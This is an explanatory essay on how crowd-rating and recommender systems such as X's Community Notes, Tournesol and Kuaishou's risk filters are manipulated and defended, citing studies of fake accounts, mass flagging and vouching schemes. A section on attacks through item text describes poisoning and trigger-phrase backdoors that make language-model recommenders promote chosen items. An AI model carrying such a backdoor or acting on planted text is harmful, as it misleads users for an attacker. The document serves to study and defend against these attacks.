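Community Notes uses matrix factorization with a constant for each rater and each note. It codes a helpful rating as 1, somewhat helpful as 0.5 and not helpful as 0, and predicts the rating that rater u gives note n as

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the general level of ratings and iᵤ is the rater's generosity. The rater's viewpoint, fᵤ, and the note's viewpoint, fₙ, are each a single number that can be positive or negative, so their product is positive when the two are on the same side. The note's own term, iₙ, is the approval that generosity and shared viewpoint do not explain. X displays a note only if iₙ is above about 0.40. To exclude notes that lean too far to one side, X also requires fₙ to be between −0.5 and 0.5.

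The system estimates all these numbers together from the ratings, without labels for which side anyone is on. The penalty on large values is weighted 0.15 for the constants and only 0.03 for the viewpoints, so the model attributes approval to a shared viewpoint where it can. An ordinary recommender would use the product of viewpoints to show people items close to their own position. Community Notes instead leaves out the product and gives each note one score for everybody.

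Suppose every rater has a viewpoint of either −0.5 (left) or 0.5 (right), and μ + iᵤ is 0.3 for all of them.

| | Helpful ratings from the left | Helpful ratings from the right | Share helpful | Note's viewpoint | Note's own term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 45 of 45 | 0 of 5 | 90% | −1 | 0.20 |
| Note B | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 75% | −0.1 | 0.45 |

Without the penalties, a note's two numbers come from a straight line drawn through the average ratings of the two sides. The slope is the note's viewpoint, and the height midway between the sides, minus 0.3, is the note's own term. Note A averages 1 on the left and 0 on the right, so its midpoint is 0.5 and its term is 0.20. Note B averages 0.8 and 0.7, so its midpoint is 0.75 and its term is 0.45. X would display only note B, although note A has three times as many supporters.

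If nobody on the right had rated note A, a line of any slope could fit the ratings, and the penalties would determine how much of the left's support was attributed to the note's term and how much to the slope. With the weights above, even if a thousand people on the left all rated the note helpful, its term would rise to only about 0.31. X also requires at least four helpful ratings from each side.

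### What changed when bridging replaced majority rule

Until 28 February 2022, X displayed notes by majority rule. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, model the old rule as requiring 84% of ratings to be helpful, which would have displayed note A but not note B. They compared 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors before and after the change. The contributors' estimated viewpoints became less clearly split into two camps, even among people who were active in both periods. Negative interactions between contributors rose from 32% to 39% of all interactions, but they followed camp lines less closely.

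Fewer notes received a verdict under the new rule, and it is unclear whether the selected notes were better. Ten outside evaluators judged 160 notes and gave the later ones a higher average score (28.8 against 15.5), but a difference of that size could easily arise by chance. The pool of contributors also grew during the period, so bridging may not have caused all of the changes.

### Biased and hostile raters

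The example above has enough raters on both sides, but many real notes do not. Truong, Wu and colleagues tested X's algorithm on simulated notes whose true helpfulness they knew (*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, 2025). When each of 2,000 raters rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm withheld only 1.3% of the helpful notes, and 7% of the notes it published were unhelpful.

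They then made the ratings as sparse as they are on X, with 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.8 million ratings. Even with honest raters, the algorithm now withheld roughly 40% or more of helpful notes, depending on the conditions. The figure passed 80% when some raters were much more generous than others. When the notes themselves were highly polarized, almost 80% of published notes were unhelpful.

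Next, Truong and colleagues added raters who deliberately voted down notes they thought were helpful. X has a filter that discards raters whose ratings match the final verdict less than two-thirds of the time. It removed most of the bad raters while they were rare. Once they made up about 12% of all raters, they changed the final verdicts, so the filter stopped working and every published note was unhelpful. Raters who attacked only one side's notes had to make up about 20% of the total to suppress all the helpful notes on that side, and they left the other side's notes unharmed. If honest raters were polarized or were biased in which notes they chose to rate, bad raters could suppress nearly all the targeted notes with as little as 5% of the total.

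X's data from June 2025 covered about 1.15 million raters, so 12% would be about 138,000 accounts, all constantly acting in bad faith. A hostile group of very active raters could be smaller, because activity is uneven. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026) found in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* that 20% of raters produce 80% of the ratings, and they suggest capping or reducing the influence of the most active.

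People do try to suppress notes. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes* describes a note on a baseless claim about Jacqueline Kennedy. Raters judged the note helpful within about three hours. The Telegram channel Shadow of Ezra then asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate it unhelpful, and about a day later the note lost its helpful status. The journalists found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and another.

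We can't be sure that the appeal removed the note, because a note also attracts honest critics once it is displayed. In *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) recalculated the scores of notes that had disappeared, leaving out ratings from people with dissimilar viewpoints, and found that the scores rose substantially. They point out that this could mean organised voting against good notes, or opponents correctly spotting bad ones.

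### How a group can fake agreement

Selvam and colleagues studied the opposite problem, in which a group wants X to display a poor note. Community Notes infers viewpoints only from past ratings, so accounts controlled by one group can appear to hold opposing viewpoints. When these accounts all support a note, the model counts their support as agreement across a divide.

Selvam and colleagues used X's data from January 2025 to estimate how many recent notes a group could push above the threshold with fewer than ten extra ratings.

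| Notes whose own term is below | If accounts take only viewpoints reached in simulation | If accounts can take any viewpoint found among real raters |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 (X's limit for "not helpful") | 0% | 0% |
| 0.13 (lowest quarter of notes) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (lower half of notes) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (all notes below the threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The main result, that a group could push up to 10.7% of below-median notes over the threshold, therefore assumes more varied accounts than the simulation produced. The group could not push the worst notes over in either case. Middling notes were vulnerable, and some of these may be accurate notes that had too little support. The estimates cover only the core model, without X's other safeguards.

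Selvam and colleagues also found that a "not helpful" rating can sometimes raise a note's score. If nearly all the raters are on one side, a low rating from the far end of that side makes the fitted line steeper and so higher at the midpoint. Tournesol's model of personal scores is monotone, which rules out such reversals at that stage.

Four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes at xAI, and Selvam was an intern on the same team. They ran their experiments offline and added a defence to X before publishing. Their position let them fix the weakness quickly, but it also meant that they assessed a defence they had helped to build.

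### X's defences

X already looked for accounts that rate the same notes in suspiciously similar ways. It also recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. Both checks work better the more often a group reuses its accounts. Requiring a minimum number of helpful ratings from each side offers little protection, since accounts that pretend to disagree will meet the requirement.

The new defence relies on ratings that X requests from some contributors, through notifications about particular notes and a "Needs Your Help" feed. X now recalculates each note's score from these ratings alone and withholds the note if the result differs too much from the original score. Because X chooses whom to ask, a group can no longer sway this score just by choosing which notes to rate. If X asked 1% of contributors about each note, the group would need about a hundred times as many accounts to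 get the same number into the sample. In Selvam and colleagues' cost model, that would raise the cost of manipulating one note from about $30 to about $3,000.

This check can only withhold notes. It does nothing for an accurate note that a Telegram channel has voted down.

X could also make attacks harder by keeping its code and ratings secret. Selvam and colleagues advise against this because public access to both lets outsiders find weaknesses and propose fixes.

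### Giving some raters more influence

In the current model, a note's own term is roughly the average of its ratings after subtracting the general level, each rater's generosity and the effect of viewpoints. Every rater counts equally in that average. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, add a number ρᵤ for each rater:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + ρᵤ × iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

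Every rater starts with ρᵤ = 1. It rises if the rater's adjusted ratings closely follow the notes' scores across many notes, and falls if the rater votes only by side, at random or always the same way. Raters with a higher ρᵤ have more influence on new notes.

Goyal and colleagues tested this on 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US election. The median rater kept almost exactly the normal influence, while raters at the 1st percentile had about half. The new model needed 26–40% fewer ratings to reach the same accuracy, so notes could appear sooner. Accuracy here means closeness to the same model's later estimate, so a model that quickly converged on a wrong answer would also score well. They therefore also tested the model on synthetic ratings with known answers. Its error was about 6% lower than the standard model's when all raters were good, and 37% lower when half were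 bad.

In another simulation, groups voted down good notes from the other side. The targeted notes' scores moved 8–39% less in the modified model than in the standard one, so the modification weakens such attacks but doesn't stop them. A patient group could rate honestly to build up influence and then use it on a few targets. A large enough group could shift the scores used as the standard for everyone else.

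Researchers disagree about which raters deserve extra weight. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) proposes favouring raters whose ratings are consistent, after allowing for the content and each rater's habits. Goyal and colleagues considered a similar scheme that favours predictable raters, and found that on X's data it gave the most influence to the most partisan ones. Someone who always votes with their own side is easy to predict. The two papers define consistency differently, so this result may not fully apply to the proposal in *Auditing the Auditors*.

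### How few notes appear

Truong and colleagues report that X had published 8.3% of submitted notes by January 2025, after an average delay of 26 hours. Reposts of a typical post have a half-life of about six hours, so most of its audience has already seen it by the time a note appears. The published share has fluctuated, peaking at 13.1% in March 2024 and standing at 8.2% in May 2025.

Meta has published even fewer. *Community Notes Alone Won't Beat Disinformation* (Mündges, 2026) reports that 900 notes became visible in the first six months of Meta's US programme. Over a similar period, Meta put fact-checking labels on about 35 million Facebook posts in the European Union. The comparison exaggerates the gap in effort, because one fact check can label many copies of a claim, but it does show that users are likely to see far fewer notes than labels. Full Fact's *Meta Oversight Board thinks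 Community Notes are inadequate as a standalone solution* reports that the Board, which advises Meta on moderation, has "serious doubts" about how far notes can address harmful misinformation. Full Fact and Mündges both argue for professional fact-checking, so they have an interest in the outcome.

Notes are least likely to appear on subjects that divide people politically. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) found that X published 27.2% of notes about scams, but only 6.7% of those about immigration and 6.3% of those about Israel and Gaza.

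Supporters can reply that a cautious system avoids publishing partisan notes, and that more notes and raters would improve coverage. X now lets AI programs write notes. fg-zettelkasten's *Community-driven API and AI writer design for openly scaling Community Notes* (2026), a summary of a paper by X's team, says a June 2026 evaluation found that these notes added to those written by people. But human raters still decide which notes appear, and their time is limited, so faster writing helps only if enough people rate the results. DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, also found that accuracy and neutral wording did not guarantee that a correction from her program would be published.

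### Agreement and truth

Mündges objects that facts do not need a consensus, and that the current rule lets partisans "hold facts hostage". Bridging still has the problem that a lower quantile had with the measles video, because people who reject vaccines can keep an accurate note's score low if they are mostly on one side of the divide.

Raters can also vote against a note without thinking it is false. Since 2023, they have been able to say that a post does not need a note (Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues, 2025, *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd*). Displayed notes are not always corrections either, as Mantzarlis (2026, *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*) points out about Meta's notes during the US midterms.

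The best argument for bridging is that a correction only helps if people believe it. DiResta has supported the idea since 2022 because a correction from ordinary users can persuade people who distrust official sources. Earlier studies cited by Truong and colleagues found that published notes are generally accurate, so the main drawback seems to be that some accurate notes never appear. Missing notes can also mislead readers. Andreou and Sirivianos cite research by Pennycook and colleagues in which warnings on some false headlines made false headlines without warnings seem more accurate.

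Mündges proposes combining the two approaches by having fact-checkers verify notes, so that urgent ones could skip the vote. On X, notes that link to fact-checking articles are already twice as likely to win agreement. The proposal would speed up corrections, but it would give authority back to fact-checkers, whom many users do not trust. In a 2019 survey that Bertani and colleagues cite, about half of Americans thought fact-checkers were biased. A platform could limit the fast route to claims with an official answer, such as the date of an election, and leave disputed interpretations to bridging.

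### Divides that one axis misses

Community Notes represents each person's viewpoint with one number, which mostly reflects left and right. Two conservatives may both approve a note about vaccines even though one trusts public health agencies and the other does not. The model places them at the same point, so the note gets no credit for bridging their disagreement.

Andreou and Sirivianos refitted X's model to 212.9 million ratings and added a second axis, which they interpret as trust in institutions. On ratings the model had not seen, the second axis reduced prediction error by 6%, while a third reduced it by only 0.3% more. Notes about COVID and Ukraine had the most extreme positions on the second axis. To check that the model was not just sorting notes by topic, they estimated raters' positions from eight other topics. Those positions still helped predict ratings of COVID and Ukraine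 notes. The test shows that raters' viewpoints differ along a second axis, but not that this axis measures trust in institutions.

They then looked at notes that had at least 100 ratings and hardly divided left from right. X had published 71.5% of those that divided people least on the trust axis, but only 11.7% of those that divided them most. To publish the rest, X would have to change its publication rule as well as add the axis to the model, because the notes' own terms stay low in both versions of the model. Requiring agreement across both divides would reduce the number of notes published, while accepting agreement across either would increase it.

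Selvam and colleagues defend the single axis on practical grounds. With more dimensions, the model might start bridging differences in tone or sense of humour, which have little to do with the disagreements that matter. Goyal and colleagues add that most raters judge too few notes to estimate several viewpoints reliably. Andreou and Sirivianos's test is good evidence that X's data can support two axes, but the choice of rule is still a value judgment.

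### How minorities fare

Bridging does not protect a minority that is spread evenly across the main divide. Suppose a note insults an ethnic group that makes up a fifth of the raters on the left and a fifth on the right. If only the group's members object, the average rating is 0.8 on both sides. With the starting level at 0.3 as before, the note's own term is 0.5, so X would display the note.

People who often disagree with the final verdict also have reasons to change how they rate notes, because X's filter can discard their ratings and new contributors must match enough verdicts before they may write notes. *Auditing the Auditors* reports that raters in the minority moved closer to the majority over time, and that controversial posts received fewer notes after X adopted rules based on consensus. Its mathematical model predicts that penalties for disagreement increase conformity. Some of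 these raters may have been persuaded, but pressure to conform could also explain part of the fall in polarization that Bertani and colleagues measured.

Goyal and colleagues reply that the viewpoint term accounts for political disagreement, so a rater does not lose influence for being partisan. An expert who notices a flaw that others miss would gain influence once later raters agreed, but would lose influence if the other raters never noticed the flaw.

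Small language communities have a simpler problem: too few raters. X published 7.76% of Greek notes, compared with 10.85% of notes overall, and the typical Greek note had 19 ratings, compared with 37 for the typical note overall. After adjusting for the number of ratings, Andreou and Sirivianos put the Greek rate at 11.68%. Of the ten language communities they studied, only Hindi stayed below the overall rate after adjustment. Recruiting raters would therefore probably help these communities more than changing the formula.

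Bridging also handles the 300 new accounts badly, whether they belong to refugees or to a single operator. If their ratings put them all at one end of the axis, their joint approval counts as support from only one side. The operator can avoid this by making the accounts appear to disagree, but the refugees do agree, so they would have to misreport their views to do the same.

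## Fake accounts, false ratings and coordinated feedback

People can mislead any system that learns from their behavior, not only Community Notes. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, cite reports that Facebook removed around 6 billion fake accounts in 2019. Real people also sell their clicks. De Toni, Consonni and colleagues (2026), in *With a Little Help From My Friends*, cite research that found 100 real users could be hired to boost a profile for between $0.80 and $3.

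### Aims and means

Attackers usually want to promote or demote an item, or make the whole service worse. *Robust Recommender System* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2023) describes two main methods, adding fake users (shilling) and changing the information attached to items. Real users can also mislead a system through their ordinary behaviour or its complaint buttons. An attack is called poisoning when false data gets into training and the system learns what the attacker wants.

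| Means | Example | Usual aim |
|---|---|---|
| Fake profiles | One operator's accounts all praise the same restaurant | Promote or bury |
| Poisoned behaviour | Hired workers play a song they don't care about | Promote |
| Mass reporting | A group flags videos it has no real objection to | Bury or degrade |
| Misleading item text | A seller calls an unknown product a bestseller | Promote |

Some campaigns are quite open. On the games platform Steam, crowds of players have given games bad reviews after public controversies, a practice known as review bombing.

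Other attacks need no fake users. *Recommender Systems for Democracy* (2025) examines Smartvote, a site that up to 20% of eligible Swiss voters used in 2023 to find candidates who share their views. Voters and candidates answer the same 75 questions, and the site ranks candidates for each voter by a distance based on the squared differences between their answers. Suppose half the voters answer 0 to a question and half answer 100. A candidate who answers 100 has an average squared distance of 5,000 from them, while one who answers 75 has an average of 3,125. Candidates can therefore be recommended more often by giving moderate answers, and the study estimates that a party could appear up to 248% more often if its candidates did this. The manipulation would be hard to detect, because a candidate who gives a moderate answer such as "rather yes" may be sincere.

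The people who run such a site have as much power as the candidates. In simulations on real answers, changing the distance formula altered a party's visibility by up to 105%, and picking a favourable subset of the questions raised it by up to 261%. These results are not evidence that anyone has done this.

### How a false rating reaches strangers

A fake review misleads the people who read it. In collaborative filtering, a fake rating also changes what the system predicts for people with similar tastes who never see it.

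Suppose matrix factorization gives each user a number p for their interest in jazz and each song a number q, and predicts a rating of p × q. Four jazz fans, all with p = 2, rate a new song 2 out of 5. The best-fitting q is 1, so the system predicts a rating of 2 for every other fan with p = 2. Then six fake accounts, also with p = 2, rate the song 5. The best-fitting q rises to 1.9, and the predicted rating for those fans rises to 3.8. If 400 fans had rated the song 2, the same six accounts would have raised the prediction only to 2.04. New and obscure items are therefore the easiest to manipulate, because they have few ratings.

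*CoSimRec* (Li, Shao and Lyu, 2026) simulated how such signals affect ordinary users' recommendations. Coordinated accounts interacted with 40 target items in a catalogue of 1,000 over 30 rounds, while ordinary users received lists of ten items. The table gives the increase in the target items' share of these lists, compared with the same simulation without an attack.

| Ranking method | News | Films | Music |
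|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 points | 0 points | 0 points |
| Popularity | 2.6 points | 14.1 points | 47.0 points |
| Mix of signals, including user feedback | 8.4 points | 15.6 points | 39.4 points |

The attack worked only where the ranking rewarded the kind of activity the accounts produced. Listeners often return to the same artists, which may explain the high figures for music, but Li and colleagues did not test this.

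They also attacked a recommender that learns from the network of links between users and films. At an injection rate of 5%, meaning few fake profiles, an obscure film rose by an average of 1,253 places but still missed the top 20. At 20%, the attack got it into the top 20 about 97% of the time. The recommender's accuracy on genuine data hardly changed, so a platform that monitored only accuracy would have missed the attack. On a larger set of film ratings, the fake profiles had almost no effect at rates up to 15% and a consistent effect only from 25%.

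Gambardella, State and colleagues (2021) built a toy simulation of film ratings in *Detecting and Quantifying Malicious Activity with Simulation-based Inference*. Malicious users in the simulation distorted the ratings more when they worked together to push the same film than when each pushed a different one.

### Attacks through item text

Recommenders built on language models also read titles and descriptions, so a seller can influence them without controlling any accounts. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes attacks that add sentences about a product's popularity with other customers. It also describes backdoors, in which an attacker plants a trigger phrase in the training text so that the model recommends any item containing the phrase, regardless of the user's preferences. According to *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025),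 text attacks require few resources and no inside access, and often work on more than one model.

There is less evidence about how much these attacks achieve. In tests on three datasets, *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* (2026) found that altered titles alone had small but real effects. The attacks can also be subtle. *Stealthy LLM-Driven Data Poisoning Attacks Against Embedding-Based Retrieval-Augmented Recommender Systems* (2025) limits the attacker to rewriting about 10% of a film's description, for instance by adding "exhilarating". Honest publicists use that word too, so a platform has to decide which promotional wording counts as manipulation.

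*GuardAgent* (2026) notes that most defences were built for recommenders that rely on behaviour or images rather than text. It proposes a language-model agent that keeps updating its own rules for spotting manipulated text. Defending against such manipulation will matter more if Meta and other companies continue to build language models into their feeds.

### Turning the "not interested" button against other users

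A recent design, the risk-controlling recommender, uses a "not interested" button to protect users. It mathematically guarantees a limit on the average share of each list that users would flag. A model estimates the risk that a user will flag each item, and the system removes items above a risk threshold and ranks the rest. If too few remain, it adds items the user has already watched without flagging.

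The guarantee comes from how the system sets the threshold. It takes data from Q users that it did not use in training, and makes the filter stricter until

Q/(Q + 1) × R + 1/(Q + 1) ≤ α

Here R is the average share of flagged items in these users' lists, and α is the limit the platform has chosen. This method, called conformal risk control, works even if the risk model is poor, provided that future users are statistically like the Q users. With a poor model, the filter has to remove more items.

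Suppose α is 2% and Q is 999, so that R can be at most about 1.9%. If ten of these users flag everything they see, they contribute about one percentage point of that. The filter must then bring the average for the other 989 down to about 0.9%. The guarantee still holds, but the attackers have made it stricter than the platform intended, so honest users lose recommendations they would have liked.

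De Toni and colleagues tested this on data from the video platform Kuaishou, where people rarely use the button. A group of about 40 users, or 1% of the total, flagged at most 1% of the videos they saw. This reduced the quality of other users' recommendations by up to 20%, measured by nDCG, which gives more credit to relevant items the higher they rank. When the group flagged 10% of the videos they saw, honest users had already seen up to 80% of the videos recommended to them.

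The 20% is a worst case in which the attackers know the system's hidden risk scores and flag the videos it rates safest, which the filter removes last. Attackers who could see only the number of likes did much less harm. When 0.2% of users flagged 10% of what they saw, the loss was about 10% if they knew the hidden scores and 2% if they could see only likes. All the attacks were simulated on recorded data, and a live platform might detect the group or respond differently.

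The attackers could not target a chosen type of video. Flagging videos with a particular tag reduced that tag's exposure no more than flagging the same number at random, because the threshold depends on the number of flags, not on which videos receive them. However, De Toni and colleagues recalculated only the threshold and left the underlying models unchanged. If a platform retrained its risk model on the false flags, the model could start rating videos with that tag as risky, and attackers might then be able to reduce the tag's exposure.

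The proposed fix gives each user a separate threshold based only on that user's own reactions, so false flags affect only the person who made them. Under the strongest attack, this raised nDCG by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 and removed about 99% of the repeated videos. It also helps when honest users press the button a lot. Under a shared threshold, someone who flags videos because they are bored with repeats could make the filter stricter for everybody, which would produce more repeats.

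New users are harder to protect this way. With a 2% limit, no threshold can satisfy the formula until a user has at least 49 recorded reactions, even if that user has never flagged anything. De Toni and colleagues suggest starting new users with a preset tolerance, or with the tolerance of their friends or of people who behave similarly. Using the tolerance of similar users would again let attackers influence strangers, if the attackers could behave enough like them.

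### Detecting suspicious accounts

The most common defence tries to find fake users and remove them before training. Zhang and colleagues list several statistics for this purpose. One of them, rating deviation from mean agreement, is

(1/n) Σ |user's rating − item's average rating| / number of ratings of the item

where the sum runs over the n items that the user has rated. Take someone who is 1 point away from the average on a film with 1,000 ratings and 3 points away on a film with five. The score is (0.001 + 0.6) / 2, or about 0.3, and nearly all of it comes from the obscure film. Attackers tend to score high because they push items that few others have rated. So would a refugee who loves a little-known film in their own language. Other detectors search for unusually dense clusters of similar accounts, and the 300 refugees would fail that test as well.

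Because most accounts are honest, even a detector with a low false alarm rate can flag more honest users than fake ones. Suppose 1% of 10,000 accounts are fake, and a detector catches 90% of the fakes but wrongly flags 5% of honest users. It flags 90 fakes and 495 honest users, so about 85% of the flagged accounts are honest. Zhang and colleagues therefore want future detectors to catch more fakes while keeping false alarms low. Some newer methods keep every account, but estimate the probability that each user is genuine and give doubtful users' data less weight during training.

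Disguise makes detection much less reliable. When the attacker in Gambardella and colleagues' simulation made no effort to hide, their method identified the account and its target almost perfectly. When the attacker imitated ordinary behaviour, the method assigned an 85% probability to there being no malicious user.

Li and colleagues used a simulation to compare defences that change the ranking instead of removing accounts. Lowering the scores of items with suspiciously synchronised activity reduced the attackers' reach in every case, whereas making lists more varied often did nothing or even helped them. But the simulated platform could measure synchronisation without error. Protesters, fans and people responding to an emergency also act in unison, so Li and colleagues recommend audits, extra checks or mild delays for such activity instead of automatic suppression.

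### Training that tolerates false data

Some false data will always get past the detectors, so other methods try to limit its effect. In adversarial training, the model learns under simulated attack. One version chooses the model's parameters θ to minimise

L(θ) + λ × (the largest L(θ + δ) for any small δ)

where L is the error on the training data, δ is a disturbance to the parameters, and λ sets how much the second term matters. This favours models that small disturbances cannot damage much. Certified training goes further and proves that a prediction can move only so far if an attacker changes no more than a set number of input features. The proof says nothing about attackers who exceed that number.

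Robust estimation methods, such as the median, limit how much each user can change a result. Farhadkhani and colleagues apply this idea to systems that learn a model of each user and a shared model. If the system penalises the squared distance between each user's model and the shared one, a single attacker can move the shared model almost anywhere with very little data. In their experiments, penalising the unsquared distance instead stopped attackers from moving it wherever they wanted.

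They also prove that, under certain mathematical conditions, someone who can only enter false data can do as much harm as someone who can tamper directly with the training updates. A good personalised system learns the preferences of anyone who supplies enough data, including someone who is faking them. Platforms therefore can't dismiss an attacker who tampers with updates as unrealistic.

### Identity checks and vouching

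Farhadkhani and colleagues argue for training only on data with a cryptographic signature that proves its source. That would stop one person from posing as 300 people, but hired workers can sign their data too.

Tournesol's email check accepts an address at the World Health Organization but not one from a free provider, because anyone can open dozens of free accounts. To avoid excluding users without a trusted address, Hoang and colleagues let users vouch for one another and calculate trust with an algorithm called LipschiTrust. It resembles PageRank, Google's early method of ranking web pages by the links between them.

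Users with a verified address start with a trust of 1 and everyone else starts with 0. Each user passes 80% of their trust along their vouches, divided equally among the people they vouch for and five imaginary recipients. The trust of user v is then

trust(v) = min{1, starting trust + 0.8 × Σ trust(u) / (5 + k(u))}

where the sum runs over everyone who vouched for v, and k(u) is the number of people for whom u has vouched. The calculation repeats until the numbers settle.

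Suppose Ana, who has a verified address, vouches only for Ben. Ben gets 0.8/6, or about 0.13, because the 0.8 is split equally between him and five imaginary recipients. If Ana also vouches for Carla, Ben and Carla each get 0.8/7, or about 0.11. Without the imaginary recipients, vouching for Carla would reduce Ben's trust from 0.8 to 0.4, which would give Ana a reason not to vouch for anyone else.

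Suppose Ana is corrupt and vouches for thousands of fake accounts. Together they get less than 0.8 units of trust from her. They can vouch for one another, but each round of vouching passes on less than 80% of the trust from the previous round, so the total stays below 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + …, which is 4. Hoang and colleagues prove that, in general, a user's vouches can change the sum of everyone's trust by at most four times the trust that the user would have without making them. Ana could therefore create at most 4 units of trust and Ben about 0.53, however many accounts they invent.

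Four units of voting rights are still a lot on a small site. Each unit can move a video's combined score by at most 0.1, so Ana's accounts could move it by up to 0.4. In the extreme case, that would lower a video's displayed score from 37 to 0.

### Votes for people nobody has vouched for

Tournesol's users asked for newcomers without trust to have some say, so Solidago gives them a limited share of the vote on each video. It adds up the trust of everyone who rated the video and calls the sum T. The extra voting rights that it can give to people with little or no trust are

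2 + 0.1 × T

It then raises everyone below a minimum to that minimum, which it sets as high as this allowance permits, up to one full vote.

Suppose ten fully trusted people have rated a video, which gives unknown accounts an allowance of three votes to share. Three unknown accounts would each get a full vote, and 300 would each get a hundredth of a vote. If no trusted person has rated the video, the unknown accounts share two votes, which is too few to get it recommended.

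This rule treats refugees and fake accounts the same if no one has vouched for them. Refugees can gain trust if a trusted person vouches for them, but trust shrinks quickly along a chain of vouches. If Ana vouches for one refugee, who then vouches for ten others, those ten get only about 0.007 each. People with friends at recognised institutions therefore start with a large advantage. A stricter check, such as requiring an identity document, might confirm that each refugee is a separate person, but it would exclude those without papers.

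Identity checks also create risks for people who need privacy. Someone who recommends a video that criticises their government or employer may face retaliation if others find out. Tournesol allows private ratings but gives them half the usual weight, because outsiders can't check them for manipulation. Its published scores also lack differential privacy, so if a score changes after a single new rating, an observer might work out how the rater voted.

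### Why no rule is safe

If half the users honestly rate a video excellent and the other half lie and rate it terrible, no calculation on the ratings can show which half is honest, because the data would look the same with the roles reversed. With vouching, the outcome depends on who holds a majority of the voting rights. In Hoang and colleagues' simulations, the scores apparently kept some accuracy even when most users were dishonest, though the paper describes those users as "trustworthy", which must be a mistake. Hoang and colleagues also assumed in the simulations that every user with a verified address was honest.

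When honest people disagree, a single attacker can cause an unavoidable error in estimates of their average rating. *Heterogeneity-calibrated Byzantine-robust distributed composite quantile regression* (2026) gives a proof that also applies to ratings. Suppose five people rate a video −10, 0, 0, 0 and 10, and one of them is an attacker. If the attacker gave the 10, the honest average is −2.5. If the attacker gave the −10, it is 2.5. Since the ratings are identical in both cases, any estimate must be wrong by at least 2.5 in one of them. If the outer ratings were −100 and 100, the unavoidable error would be 25.

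The median of the honest ratings is 0 in both cases, so a system that needs only the median avoids this problem, though it is still vulnerable when a community is evenly divided.

*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020) describes the same problem in machine learning, where a server cannot distinguish an attack from valuable data about an unusual person, no matter how long it trains. Farhadkhani and colleagues also object to discarding outliers on ethical grounds. When users report which words are abusive, honest people will disagree, and discarding the unusual answers may exclude a minority's view of the insults directed at it.

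### When coordination improves a feed

Users sometimes coordinate to correct a recommender's mistakes. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, studied fans who try to promote a little-known artist by each adding one song to playlists they already own. They simulated the campaign on a model used by the streaming service Deezer, which they trained on a million Spotify playlists. Fans who controlled less than 0.01% of the playlists could get the song up to 40 times as many recommendations as an average song that appeared equally often in the data. The gain depended heavily on where in the playlists they put the song, and using the same position every time achieved little.

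Other listeners lost very few relevant recommendations. Even when the fans controlled more than 3% of playlists, recommending their song displaced a relevant one in less than 15% of cases. The lost recommendations were spread across artists of varying popularity. The model normally gave 80% of its recommendations to 10% of artists, so there was an imbalance to correct.

Fedorova and colleagues explain why such campaigns can help minorities. A recommender that describes each user with a short list of numbers cannot capture every pattern, and it loses the least accuracy by dropping the tastes of small groups. If enough mainstream users engage with an item that a small group loves, the pattern becomes too large to drop, and the group starts to get suitable recommendations. If the mainstream users engage too much, the system will wrongly classify them as members of the group.

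They tested this on data from Goodreads, a site for book lovers, with a recommender built on a language model. In the simulation, 80% of the readers of popular books also engaged with ten neglected authors. Before this, the recommender suggested one of these authors to 7% of the test users who liked his books. Afterwards, it suggested him to all of them. The overall share of at least partly correct recommendations fell by no more than 0.2%. But each author had only 10 to 26 such test users, and 80% is far more participation than a real campaign could expect. Smaller efforts are common. In Fedorova and colleagues' survey of 100 people, 32 said they had deliberately engaged with content, or avoided it, to influence what others see.

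These campaigns are technically hard to distinguish from poisoning, because both give the system signals that do not reflect people's own tastes. A platform could allow coordination by real people and forbid fake accounts. That rule would protect the fans and the readers, but also a thousand real people who coordinate to promote a false video about vaccines. To treat the vaccine group differently, the platform has to judge the video itself.

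## When users, content or the algorithm change

A recommender that resists every attack can still fail when conditions change for ordinary reasons. Research on robustness mostly omits this problem. Zhang and colleagues, for example, call a recommender robust if its test results barely change when someone alters a limited amount of its training data. The test data stay the same, so a recommender could meet this definition and still fail during an election campaign unlike anything in its data.

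### New people, new items and new rankers

Boutilier and colleagues describe an idealised recommender to show how much designers usually take for granted, including two assumptions that are not reliably true in practice: that new users resemble current ones, and that what the model has learned from existing items also holds for new ones.

A change in who uses the platform breaks the first assumption. In January 2025, with a US ban on TikTok approaching, many Americans moved to RedNote, a mainly Chinese-language app, and called themselves TikTok refugees. According to *Rejection or Inclusion in the Emotion-Identity Dynamics of TikTok Refugees on RedNote* (2025), RedNote gave new users extra traffic, and posts comparing the cost of pet care got three times the usual distribution. But *Discipline and Resistance* (2025) reports that the algorithm gradually limited the newcomers' reach. *Refugees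 of the Digital Space* (2025) found that the newcomers also kept largely to content from their own culture. A model trained on Chinese users therefore had little relevant data about their interests. Outsiders cannot tell whether the newcomers' reach fell because the novelty wore off, because the model predicted little interest, or because RedNote changed a rule.

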